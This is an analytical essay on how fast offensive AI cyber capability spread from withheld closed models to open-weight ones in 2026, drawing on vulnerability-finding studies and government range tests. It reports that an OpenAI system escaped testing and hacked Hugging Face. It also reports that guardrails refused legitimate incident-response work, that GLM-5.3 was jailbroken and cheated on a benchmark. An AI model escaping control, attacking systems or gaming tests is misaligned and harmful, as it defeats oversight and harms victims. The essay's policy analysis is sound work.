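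Duplicate reports don't give a rate, because nobody knows how many flaws only one person found. Two experiments come closer to giving one. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) had ten models search 20 software projects for bugs of all kinds, not only security flaws, and compared the results with 2,457 bugs that maintainers later fixed. The models found bugs similar to one another's but different from the maintainers'. For the typical category of bug, repeated runs of GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheap OpenAI model, overlapped with each other 6.3 times as much as with the maintainers' fixes. Another model had an 87% chance of finding one of the maintainers' bugs if all nine Luna runs had found it, and a 5% chance if none had.

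On average, though, only 57% of what one Luna run reported turned up in another. Paina and colleagues describe a stable core of bugs that the model finds nearly every time and an endless supply of rare ones that it finds occasionally. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), which tested models on JavaScript code, shows a similar split. Of the flaws models found that the security company Snyk's own scanner had also flagged, 85% appeared in all five repeated scans. Of the models' additional reports, some of which may have been false alarms, only 14% did.

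So *q* has no single value. It is probably high for flaws that are easy for AI to find and low for the rest. Defenders who run a good model over their code for a few months should remove many of the flaws that a criminal with a similar model would find first. This will do less to stop a well-funded group that keeps searching for the rare flaws.

*q* can be low simply because defenders find many more flaws than a weaker attacker does. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, November 2026) reports how many flaws seven models found in twelve core components of Windows. GPT-6 Sol, a closed model from OpenAI, found 116, and the open-weight GLM-5.3 found 13. The counts for each component show that the two models found at most 12 of the same flaws. At that maximum, an attacker with GLM-5.3 would have found only about 10% of Sol's flaws,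 but a defender who fixed everything Sol found would have left the attacker with one of its 13 flaws.

The real overlap may well be much smaller. Kim and colleagues report that for 77 of 110 zero-day finds, another model had already examined the same part of the program but never reported a flaw there. Sol, the strongest model in the test, was also nowhere near exhausting the supply of flaws. It was still finding new ones quickly when its budget ran out, with 43 of the 116 coming in the last third.

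For some flaws, restraint buys no time. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) notes that researchers can already find many of the same bugs without models like Mythos. Attackers probably can too, so defenders should fix these flaws even while Mythos Preview is withheld. Withholding the model matters more for exploit development, where its lead was clearer.

### Published fixes and slow updates

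One objection is that the repairs themselves help attackers, because a fix shows where the flaw was. Kim and colleagues showed this while preparing their test. They built a system that compares Windows components before and after each security update and has an AI agent work out what Microsoft fixed. With people checking the results, the system identified 228 flaws, although Microsoft doesn't publish the source code.

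Whether publishing a fix does more good than harm depends on how likely attackers are to find the flaw without it and on how many people install it. Suppose attackers study every fix and exploit every flaw they learn about. If defenders leave a flaw unfixed, attackers find it with probability *q* and can use it against every machine. If defenders publish a fix, attackers are certain to learn of the flaw but can use it only against the share *u* of machines without the fix. On average, publishing exposes fewer machines if *u* is smaller than *q*. If *q* is 5%, more than 95% of machines would need the fix before attackers were ready, but if *q* is 40%, a little over 60% would be enough.

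This is a harsh test, since attackers exploit only some of the flaws they learn about, and every user who later updates reduces the damage. But it shows that the objection is strongest for obscure flaws and weakest for those that everybody's tools are finding.

Restraint also gives users more time to install each fix, as long as attackers lack a model like Mythos Preview. An attacker who has worked out what a fix repaired still needs an exploit. The human experts in Ablon and Bogart's data took a median of 22 days to develop one after finding a flaw, while Mythos Preview could do such work overnight.

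Many users are slow to install updates. Ablon and Bogart note that attackers need zero-days only against organisations that keep their software up to date, because old flaws work against the others. Three weeks after the Glasswing announcement, Chmura (2026), in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, predicted more attacks through known but unpatched vulnerabilities in the following months.

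The simple model leaves out this delay. If it takes *d* months to write a fix and get it installed, defenders close in time only the flaws they find in the first *L* − *d* months. Under Project Zero's deadlines, a six-month lead gives them two months to find flaws. If they find 10% of the remaining flaws each month, 81% are still open when the lead ends. If they could write and install fixes in one month, 59% would still be open. Cutting the delay from four months to one would therefore help as much as three more months of restraint, and it wouldn't require any AI developer's permission.

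### A head start for whom?

In *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), Schneier and David Lie accept that it makes sense to start with the largest software makers, but object to a private company deciding alone "which pieces of our critical global infrastructure get defended first". They worry most about software that differs from the popular programs models learn from, including that of industrial control systems, medical devices and regional banks. Mythos alone may be worse at finding flaws in such software, but an attacker who knows the field could make up for that, and the programme's fifty companies can't supply the same expertise for the defence.

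Fixes to shared software such as Linux reach people outside the Glasswing programme, but a hospital whose equipment runs on a small supplier's code benefits only from the delay. If the supplier doesn't use the delay to fix its code, the hospital will be just as exposed when it ends.

Schneier and Lie therefore want structured access for academic researchers and specialists in these fields. Wider access would raise the risk of misuse or of unauthorised access, like that through Anthropic's vendor, which would shorten the lead. Suppose, in the simple model, that wider access doubled the pace of repair from 10% to 20% a month. If it also cut a five-month lead to three months, 51% of flaws would remain instead of 59%, so wider access would be worth the risk. If it cut the lead to two months, 64% would remain, and it would have been better to keep access to the smaller group.

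## The cases for open access and for rules that bind every developer

Under Project Glasswing, one company decided who could use a Mythos-level model. Advocates of open access object that this shuts out too many defenders. Those who favor binding rules argue that it can't stop a company that never agreed to hold back from publishing a similar model.

### Defenders outside the programme

Z.ai argued for open access when it announced GLM-5.3 in August. According to Baptista and Chen of Reuters, it said that open-source developers and smaller security teams should have advanced cyber-defence tools, and that a few closed-model providers should not control those tools. Z.ai wrote on X that a world with open attack surfaces "must also have an open shield," according to Axios.

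The complaint has some merit. Glasswing's members don't include the volunteer who maintains a small library or the supplier whose code runs a hospital's equipment. Anyone with the hardware can run an open-weight model without applying for access. They can also train it further on their own code, which might help with the unusual industrial and medical software that worries Schneier and Lie.

eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai's public ledger lists 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects. But a company can scan other people's code without publishing its model's weights. It can also run a programme like Z.ai's "Open Source Shield", in which Z.ai audits selected projects and gives their maintainers access to a model. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, described the programme to Reuters as "a kind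 of 'Project Glasswing' with Chinese characteristics". Open weights add help for the defenders whom no programme selects.

Hugging Face, the model-hosting site, became the best-known example of such a defender in July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how an autonomous AI agent got in through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. The security team wanted to use a model to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 logged events. They first tried closed models, which *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* names as Claude Opus and Fable, but the providers' guardrails blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. The team then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

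The attacker turned out to be an OpenAI system that had got loose during testing. Ng (2026) argues in *When Guardrails Go Wrong* that the episode shows open models make cyber defence easier. A closed model carried out the attack, guardrails on other closed models hindered the defenders, and an open model helped them. Ng compares a language model to a hammer, whose maker can do only so much to make it safe. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, goes further, saying that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

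Hugging Face is more cautious in its own disclosure. It advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own infrastructure, but adds that this is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". A verification scheme for incident responders could have prevented the refusals. But the responders would still have sent the logs, and the credentials in them, to an outside company. Defenders can avoid that only by running the model themselves.

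The episode is weaker evidence for publishing a model as strong as Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2 was good enough at reading the attacker's logs even though it is much worse than GLM-5.3 at writing exploits, so reading such logs evidently doesn't take much exploit-writing skill.

### Open models as a counterweight

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, is more concerned about who holds power. In *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, written in the week of the Glasswing announcement, he argued that relying on one private company for the security of essential infrastructure "is not a tenable equilibrium". In *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, Lambert and Xu (2026) call Anthropic and OpenAI a duopoly and open models "the only counterweight" for startups, universities and businesses. Their example of the power they fear is that Anthropic had reduced its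 most advanced model's capability when people used it to improve someone else's model. By October, Lambert (2026) was arguing in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that open models "are providing balance".

*We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, raises the related worry that gated releases may concentrate power in a few companies and American agencies and draw money and attention away from repairing weak infrastructure.

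Lambert and Xu add that open-source software is safer because many people can inspect it. This is less true of open-weight models, because nobody can read billions of weights the way a programmer reads source code, and many "open" releases leave out the training data. Outsiders can still test an open model more freely than a closed one.

Lambert didn't want every capability published at once, and in April called the usual delay of six to 18 months between closed and open models "a total blessing" and accepted that cyber abuse might make some open releases "morally grey". Lambert also expected hardware to keep most people from running a model like Mythos Preview, and guessed that running one would take about a hundred Nvidia H100 chips, at around $10,000 a day.

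GLM-5.3 undercut both expectations. Within about five months, by Lambert's own account, it crossed the threshold that Mythos Preview had set. It also needs far less hardware. Saxe writes in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that eight H200s, a newer chip, are enough to run GLM-5.2, which has the same base model as GLM-5.3. At roughly Lambert's price per chip, they would cost around $1,000 a day. The balance that Lambert praised in April therefore depended on a delay that one company could shorten by choosing to publish. Lambert has since made the separate claim that even an open-weight Mythos in April would have done limited harm.

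### Was safety the real reason?

Some critics doubt that Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview for safety reasons. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, suspects it was marketing. He points out that Anthropic called the model too dangerous to release, that its valuation then jumped, and that two months later it "tacked some guardrails on" and was selling a version to anyone. A programmer who blogs as swelljoe (2026), in *Will It Mythos?*, suspects the model was too expensive to offer widely when Anthropic was short of computing capacity. Mike Masnick of Techdirt thinks the truth probably lies between hype and appropriate caution.

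If the danger was mostly hype, other models should be able to do what Mythos Preview did, and there is some evidence that they can find the same vulnerabilities. Newport reports in *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?* that the security expert Stanislav Fort tested eight existing models on the FreeBSD flaw, and all eight found it. swelljoe tried a range of models on nine bugs that Mythos had found, telling each model only which file to look at. GPT-5.5 and Gemma 4, a small open-weight model from Google, each found four, though Gemma got extra attempts because its software kept crashing. All the models did worse than swelljoe had expected.

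Neither test compares the models fairly, because both start from bugs that Mythos is known to have found. Mythos would get a perfect score by construction, while the other models get no credit for bugs it missed. The tests also cover only finding flaws, whereas the larger advance was in writing exploits. Marcus, in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, does address exploits, objecting that the exploit tests ran with sandboxing turned off. That is a fair criticism of the Firefox results but doesn't apply to the FreeBSD exploit. AISI, which doesn't sell models, also measured a large jump. So the capability was real, although announcing it may also have been good publicity.

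The suspicion that Anthropic lacked capacity is harder to test from outside. Lambert noted in April that the preview cost five times as much as Claude Opus, which fits a model that is expensive to run. But a company short of chips can put a model on general sale and let a high price limit demand. The later models provide better evidence. According to Baptista and Chen, Mythos 5 is a version of Fable 5 without the cyber safeguards, so the two should cost about the same to run. A shortage of chips therefore can't explain why Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale but offered Mythos 5 only to vetted organisations. It could still explain part of the wait between April and June, but finding out would probably take Anthropic's own records of its spare capacity.

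The motive for withholding the model made no difference to how long attackers went without it. The motive matters more for predicting what companies will do next. A company that withholds a model because it lacks chips will release it when it gets more. If withholding a model raises a company's valuation, restraint costs less than it appears to, and rivals have a selfish reason to copy it.

### The least careful developer

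Suppose that Anthropic's caution is both sincere and permanent. Attackers can still choose among everybody's models. Let *u*<sub>i</sub> be the offensive capability that an attacker can get out of developer *i*'s model despite its safeguards. The best that attackers can get from any of *n* developers is then

*U* = max(*u*<sub>1</sub>, *u*<sub>2</sub>, …, *u*<sub>n</sub>)

A developer that tightens its safeguards lowers *U* only if attackers were getting more from its model than from any other. ExploitBench scores are a rough measure of how much attackers can get from each model. GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, scores 54.4%. Anthropic's restraint still helps, because publishing the weights of Mythos 5 would give attackers a model that scores 78.0%. But neither Anthropic nor a new law can bring *U* below 54.4%, because nobody can recall the copies of GLM-5.3. A law could only keep the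 next release from raising *U* further, and only if it applied to whichever developer was making that release.

The central argument for binding rules depends on how much safeguards differ between developers, and the evidence is that they differ a great deal. In tests by the nonprofit SaferAI, reported by The Next Web, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the test. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, and that the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but SaferAI's results for the earlier model are consistent with theirs. Far.ai, another nonprofit, also found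 hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards on almost any request, in closed models from xAI and Google, though those companies can at least repair their models.

SaferAI's Henry Papadatos concludes that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities" and calls Delangue's claim about fending off millions of attacks overstated. Papadatos says a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can. Both would get an open model on the same day, and the gang is likely to use it first.

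Saxe, a security researcher, says open weights also help attackers avoid leaving evidence. Criminals who use a closed model leave a record of their methods and targets with the developer, which Saxe compares to "hiding in a panopticon", but they can avoid this by running GLM-5.2 on rented or stolen hardware. Saxe expects a black market to develop around private access to such models. The risk of exposure didn't deter the man in Addis Ababa, who used closed models, but it probably deterred more careful attackers.

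However, Saxe doesn't conclude that governments should ban open models. Saxe thinks attackers already have what they need, and wants as many defenders as possible to get the best closed models, even if some attackers also get them. So one can accept that open release is dangerous and still think restricting access is the wrong response.

The least-careful-developer argument is also a problem for its proponents, because a law in one country binds only the developers there and so has the same limit as one company's restraint, on a larger scale. Lambert argues that if the United States stopped building the best open models, another country would become the centre of the technology. Rules that bind every developer need agreement between governments, or at least between those whose companies are near the frontier.

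### Tiered release

In *Beyond the Binary*, a report from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose a middle course between a ban and free release. They note that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Without common standards, they write, even well-meant efforts by individual developers "may prove insufficient".

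Their best example is gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model of 2025. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, recounts that OpenAI delayed the model, trained a copy to carry out malicious tasks, and released it after concluding that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing models. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability without presenting comparable tests. Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI's standard is "a moving target". Each release raises the level of danger against which the next developer measures its model, so small increases in danger that are each acceptable by that standard can add up to a large one.

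Özcan and colleagues propose that developers release a model as openly as its demonstrated safety allows. AI safety institutes and experts in fields such as infrastructure would set the thresholds. Most models would stay open. If a model exceeded a threshold but had clear scientific value, only verified researchers could download the weights, much as UK Biobank gives only approved researchers its medical data. Other researchers could use the model in a hosted environment without getting the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier.

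Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 looked a little like tiered release, but Z.ai announced at the start roughly when it would publish the weights. Under tiered release, a developer publishes them only once it can show that doing so is safe.

Weights released through verified downloads can leak, and a single leak is enough to defeat the restriction. If 200 institutions hold them and each has a 1% chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak is 87%. Hosted access avoids this risk, but Hugging Face could not have used it and kept its attack logs in-house. The scheme also needs every capable developer to take part. Özcan and colleagues expect it to develop through a mix of voluntary guidelines and binding law, and a developer that ignores the guidelines could still set the level of risk for everyone.

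### The factual questions

People who think offensive cyber capabilities will inevitably spread, people who want to delay the spread, advocates of open access, and advocates of binding rules disagree partly about facts. They also disagree about who ought to have power over the security of the world's software, which no measurement will settle.

1. **How long is the lag?** If it is only a few weeks, withholding a model achieves almost nothing, and the delay that Lambert welcomed is gone as well. If it is closer to a year, defenders can get a lot done before attackers catch up.
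2. **How do rivals catch up?** A leading developer can do little about rivals that get there through their own research. If they depend on distillation, it can slow them by limiting access to its model, and lawmakers have a particular practice to regulate.
3. **What did defenders do with the head start?** The case for restraint needs fixes that people actually installed. A long list of discovered flaws isn't enough.
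4. **How much harm has wider access done so far?** Little harm would favour open access and make binding rules hard to justify. Serious harm would favour the rules, unless attackers mostly used closed models.
5. **Do other developers hold back too?** If they do, the spread is less inevitable than it looks, and voluntary restraint may be enough for a while. If even one strong developer keeps publishing its weights, the others can't make up for it by being more careful.

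## How far behind rivals are

OpenAI, Anthropic's closest rival, was hardly behind, as its GPT-5.5 made a comparable jump in cyber capability in the same month as Mythos Preview. Developers of open-weight models took five to eight months to catch up, depending on how close a match is required. Their lag was longer than the few weeks that would make restraint nearly worthless, but well short of a year.

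### OpenAI in April

AISI tests models on narrow tasks and cyber ranges. Each narrow task tests one skill, often through a "capture the flag" puzzle, where the solver breaks into a program to retrieve hidden text. Cyber ranges require a whole attack. The best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines and requires a 32-step attack, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

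GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of the hardest narrow tasks on average, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview, according to Digital Today, a Korean news site. In one task, GPT-5.5 took less than 11 minutes to work out how an unfamiliar program worked, which might have taken a human expert 12 hours. It also completed The Last Ones in two of ten attempts. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI's view that the recent gains were not limited to a single model family.

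AISI later tested a stronger version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, compared with three for GPT-5.5, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The version that Glasswing's members received also completed Cooling Tower, a simulation of industrial control equipment, in three of ten attempts. Epoch AI notes that every other model had failed that simulation.

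The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a similar split between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) includes both models' scores on ExploitBench, which uses 41 recent vulnerabilities in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The model gets a vulnerable copy of the engine and the fix, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. The score is the share of 16 milestones it reaches, from triggering the flaw to running code of its own choosing. Mythos Preview scored 57.2% and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7%, but GPT-5.5 led 70.5% to 65.6% on a set of capture-the-flag puzzles.

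OpenAI caught up on puzzles within weeks but was still behind in exploit development, which was most of what Anthropic was withholding. It closed that gap later in the year. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, has a benchmark called CyScenarioBench, in which a model must carry out an attack with several stages that depend on one another. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed 29.2% of runs on this benchmark and Mythos 5 completed 36.7%. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports average scores of 27% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 59% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra.

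Anthropic was therefore only briefly the sole developer with capabilities like these. If OpenAI had published GPT-5.5's weights, attackers would have had much of Mythos Preview's capability by the end of April. The capabilities they actually got depended on the developers of open-weight models.

### Open-weight models before August

AISI measures the lag by matching an open-weight model with a leading closed model that performed about as well, then counting the months between their releases. For its July 2026 study, it used 70 narrow tasks. The easiest 18 suit someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, and the hardest eight require at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task.

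GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The gap was wider on The Last Ones, where each model had ten runs. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4-Pro fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the leading models when it was released.

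Based on these results, AISI estimates a lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The estimate describes the best open-weight models, as V4-Pro's performance on the range shows. AISI is less confident in the range results than in the narrow-task results because it has fewer ranges than narrow tasks.

Open-weight models were also cheaper to run. At the developers' list prices, an attempt at a range that used its full allowance of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 range attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5, but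 extra attempts don't help if the model can never get past a particular step.

CAISI arrived at much the same lag by a different route. It assumes that each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and that the model's chance of success is

1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ − δ)</sup>)

CAISI estimates models' abilities and tasks' difficulties together from many models' results, so it can compare models that took partly different tests. A model succeeds half the time on a task whose difficulty equals its ability. By this method, the cyber ability of the open-weight GLM-5.2 in June was similar to that of the closed Opus 4.6 in February, a lag of four months. But GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 57.2% for Mythos Preview. Nobody yet knew how long open-weight models would take to match the closed models of April, and AISI warned in July that its estimate did not settle this.

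Moonshot AI released the next model, Kimi K3, on 16 July, and the government institutes UK AISI and CAISI tested it together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) puts it ahead of GLM-5.2 but well behind the leading American models. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, while those models averaged 76.2%. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, Kimi K3 step 17 and the leading American models step 28.5.

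Kimi K3 completed the range once in ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. TechInformed reports that Moonshot later published the model's weights. But Kimi K3 never completed an exploit on ExploitBench. Almost four months after the Glasswing announcement, the best open-weight models could sometimes carry out a whole attack on an easy target, but they still lacked the skill that had worried Anthropic most.

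### GLM-5.3

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 in late August. Fasano and colleagues report that in September CAISI found it to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Evaluators disagree about how close it came to Mythos Preview.

Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 was very close to Mythos Preview at developing exploits. In their tests, GLM-5.3 built a working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (about 12%), compared with 56 (about 14%) for Mythos Preview, and the difference could easily be chance. Z.ai measured GLM-5.3's ExploitBench score at 54.4%, also close to the 57.2% that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview, although different teams ran those two tests. The lag in exploit development was therefore roughly a little under five months, from 7 April to the end of August.

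Epoch AI estimates a longer gap. Its cyber index combines about fifteen benchmarks into a single score. *Open-weight models*, a page of Epoch AI's short analyses, reports that GLM-5.3's score in October matched that of the best closed models six to seven months earlier. If Epoch AI counts back from GLM-5.3's release in August, the model was level with the closed models of January or February and still behind Mythos Preview.

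Epoch AI also tracks general capability, where open-weight models have trailed by an average of four months since January 2026. The two figures cover different periods, but they suggest that open-weight developers are further behind in hacking than in general capability. That would fit the evidence from Kimi K3, which was strong at programming but poor at exploitation.

GLM-5.3 was also some way behind Mythos Preview at long attacks in Irregular's tests. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that it completed three of the 13 scenarios in CyScenarioBench at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. In those three, it used a foothold in one application to reach internal services, found other routes through the network and worked across several machines. Because it never completed the other ten, its average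 success rate could not have been higher than about 23%, while Mythos Preview averaged 29.2%. This comparison assumes that Irregular didn't change the scenarios between the two tests.

These findings are compatible if GLM-5.3 had nearly caught up in building exploits for a known flaw but not in running a whole operation. An attacker with some skill can direct the operation and have the model build the exploit. The capability Anthropic withheld became available to that attacker in late August, sooner than to one who wanted the model to do everything.

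### The December result

That wait probably ended in November. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights a month later. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that it was the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5 on the institute's ranges. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June, and it was modestly stronger than Mythos Preview.

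AISI tested Claude Mythos 5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro on three new ranges with better defences than The Last Ones. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, describes the first, Doing Life, as a small company network with real-time antivirus on every machine and weaker login methods switched off. Both models had the same tools and no internet access. AISI switched off Mythos 5's safeguards and ran Kimi K3.1 Pro as Moonshot had released it.

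*Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack on the Doing Life network in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version of the network, Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded once, while Mythos 5 came close but never finished. Both failed on Zero Energy, the hardest range.

Ten attempts per model are too few to tell which is better. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate of 7% to 65%, and two in ten with a rate of 3% to 56%. Still, the result makes it unlikely that Kimi K3.1 Pro is far behind.

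Each successful attack with Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42. If its true success rate on Doing Life is 30%, seven independent attempts would give an attacker a 92% chance of at least one success. The seven would cost under $300 if failed attempts cost no more than successful ones. But on a real network, failed attempts might alert defenders.

By then the closed models had improved. A week earlier, AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) had reported how three OpenAI models did on Zero Energy. Unlike most ranges, Zero Energy has no route planted by its designers, and its design went through a security review, so a model has to find its own way in. GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and a technical fault stopped the twelfth, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12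 Tests* (2026).

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. But Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI had also disabled the model's safeguards, and no security team was watching the network. Even so, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3.1 Pro are both far behind GPT-6.2 Astra.

The main measurements of the lag are as follows.

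| Evaluator | Open-weight model | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, narrow tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, narrow tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, combined cyber score | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Fasano and colleagues, exploits | GLM-5.3 | Mythos Preview | Just under 5 months |
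| Epoch AI, cyber index | GLM-5.3 | Closed frontier | 6–7 months |
| AISI, new ranges | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mythos 5 | About 5 months |

Most of the figures put rivals four to seven months behind. Under Project Zero's deadlines, that lag leaves defenders at most three months to find a flaw, and possibly no time at all.

### Anthropic's forecasts

In April, Logan Graham of Anthropic expected other companies to release comparable models in six to 18 months, or between October 2026 and October 2027. If closed models count, GPT-5.5 was nearly comparable within weeks. For models that anyone can download, the date depends on what "comparable" means. GLM-5.3 roughly matched Mythos Preview in exploit development, and its weights appeared in late August, more than a month before Graham's period began. Kimi K3.1 Pro met a stricter standard by matching Mythos 5 across whole attacks. Its weights appeared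 in November, seven to eight months after the Glasswing announcement.

The forecast was therefore right that the capability would spread, but it spread sooner than most of the forecast range. Defenders who planned around the middle of that range would have expected to have a year, but they had five to eight months.

Cheng and colleagues had forecast late November 2026 to May 2027. Kimi K3.1 Pro arrived at about the start of that period, and GLM-5.3 about three months before it. Anthropic itself seems to think the wait for similar models ended with GLM-5.3. Fasano and colleagues describe Glasswing as a head start over attackers with similar models, and wrote in September that "those models have now arrived".

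According to Martin, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects open-weight models to reach today's closed frontier in 2027. That frontier now includes the two models that completed Zero Energy. If the lag stays at four to seven months, counting from AISI's report on 1 December, an open-weight model should be able to complete it between April and July. The NCSC's forecast is a cautious extension of the recent pattern. It would be wrong only if open-weight developers slowed down considerably or stopped publishing their strongest models.

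### A steady lag and a rising level

AISI concluded in December that the gap had "broadly held" while the capability of openly available models had risen. Both can be true because the lag is a distance in time. Let *F*(*t*) be the capability of the best closed model at time *t*, and *L* the lag. The best open-weight model then has capability

*O*(*t*) = *F*(*t* − *L*)

If the lag *L* stays the same, open-weight models repeat the closed models' progress *L* months later, including any sudden jumps. In June 2026 the best open-weight model was about as good as the closed models of February, which rarely built a complete exploit. In November the best open-weight model was about as good as the closed models of June, which often did. Attackers therefore gained a great deal in those five months, even though the lag hardly changed.

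A hospital with fixed defences has to withstand attacks that use any model attackers can download, so how capable those models are matters more to it than how far they lag behind closed models. The lag matters to defenders who can use the closed models, because it determines how long they stay ahead of those attackers.

How far ahead they are also depends on how fast the closed models improve. AISI tracks the length of task that a model can finish with 80% reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 every 4.7 months, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The ratio between the tasks that closed and open models can handle is

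2<sup>*L*/*D*</sup>

where *D* is the doubling time. With the 2025 lag of about eight months and a doubling time of eight months, closed models could handle tasks twice as long. With a lag of 5.5 months and a doubling time of 4.7 months, they could handle tasks about 2.3 times as long. So even though the lag shrank by almost a third, the closed models may have kept all of their advantage. This is a rough calculation that assumes open-weight models follow the same curve, but it shows why a shorter lag doesn't necessarily mean that open-weight developers are catching up. It does mean that defenders have fewer months in which to use the advantage.

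The measured lag also describes the past. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of benchmark results, gives the example of DeepSeek's R1, which passed a certain threshold 4.3 months after OpenAI's o1-preview. One could date that lag to either model's release. A defender who has just seen a new closed model wants to know how long open-weight developers will take to match it, which nobody can measure until they have. In April, the lag of earlier models was the best guide available, although a jump as large as Mythos Preview's could have taken much longer to copy. It ended up taking about as long as smaller advances had.

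### How far to trust the tests

In most of these tests, no one defends the network. The Last Ones also has no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms. The newer ranges have antivirus and stricter settings, but still no human defenders. According to Martin, AISI cautions that success on them doesn't necessarily mean a model could break into a well-defended network. The tests are therefore better for comparing models than for predicting how many real attacks would succeed. Even the comparison could change if, for example, one model set off many more alarms than another.

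The samples are also small. AISI's range results come from a handful of networks, with about ten attempts on each. CAISI and AISI could run only a few tests on Kimi K3 because of how Moonshot hosted it, and they estimated its overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone. When a model gets stuck on a range, the evaluators often can't tell whether it lacks hacking skill or just loses track of a long task. A better harness might fix the second problem quickly.

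Evaluations may understate what a model can do. AISI made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance in July, and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result. Models were also still making progress on The Last Ones when they reached the limit of 100 million tokens, so an attacker willing to use more could get further. Small differences in set-up also affect scores. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench in early July, and at 24% in a joint assessment with AISI two weeks later. A lead of two or three points therefore means very little when different teams tested the models.

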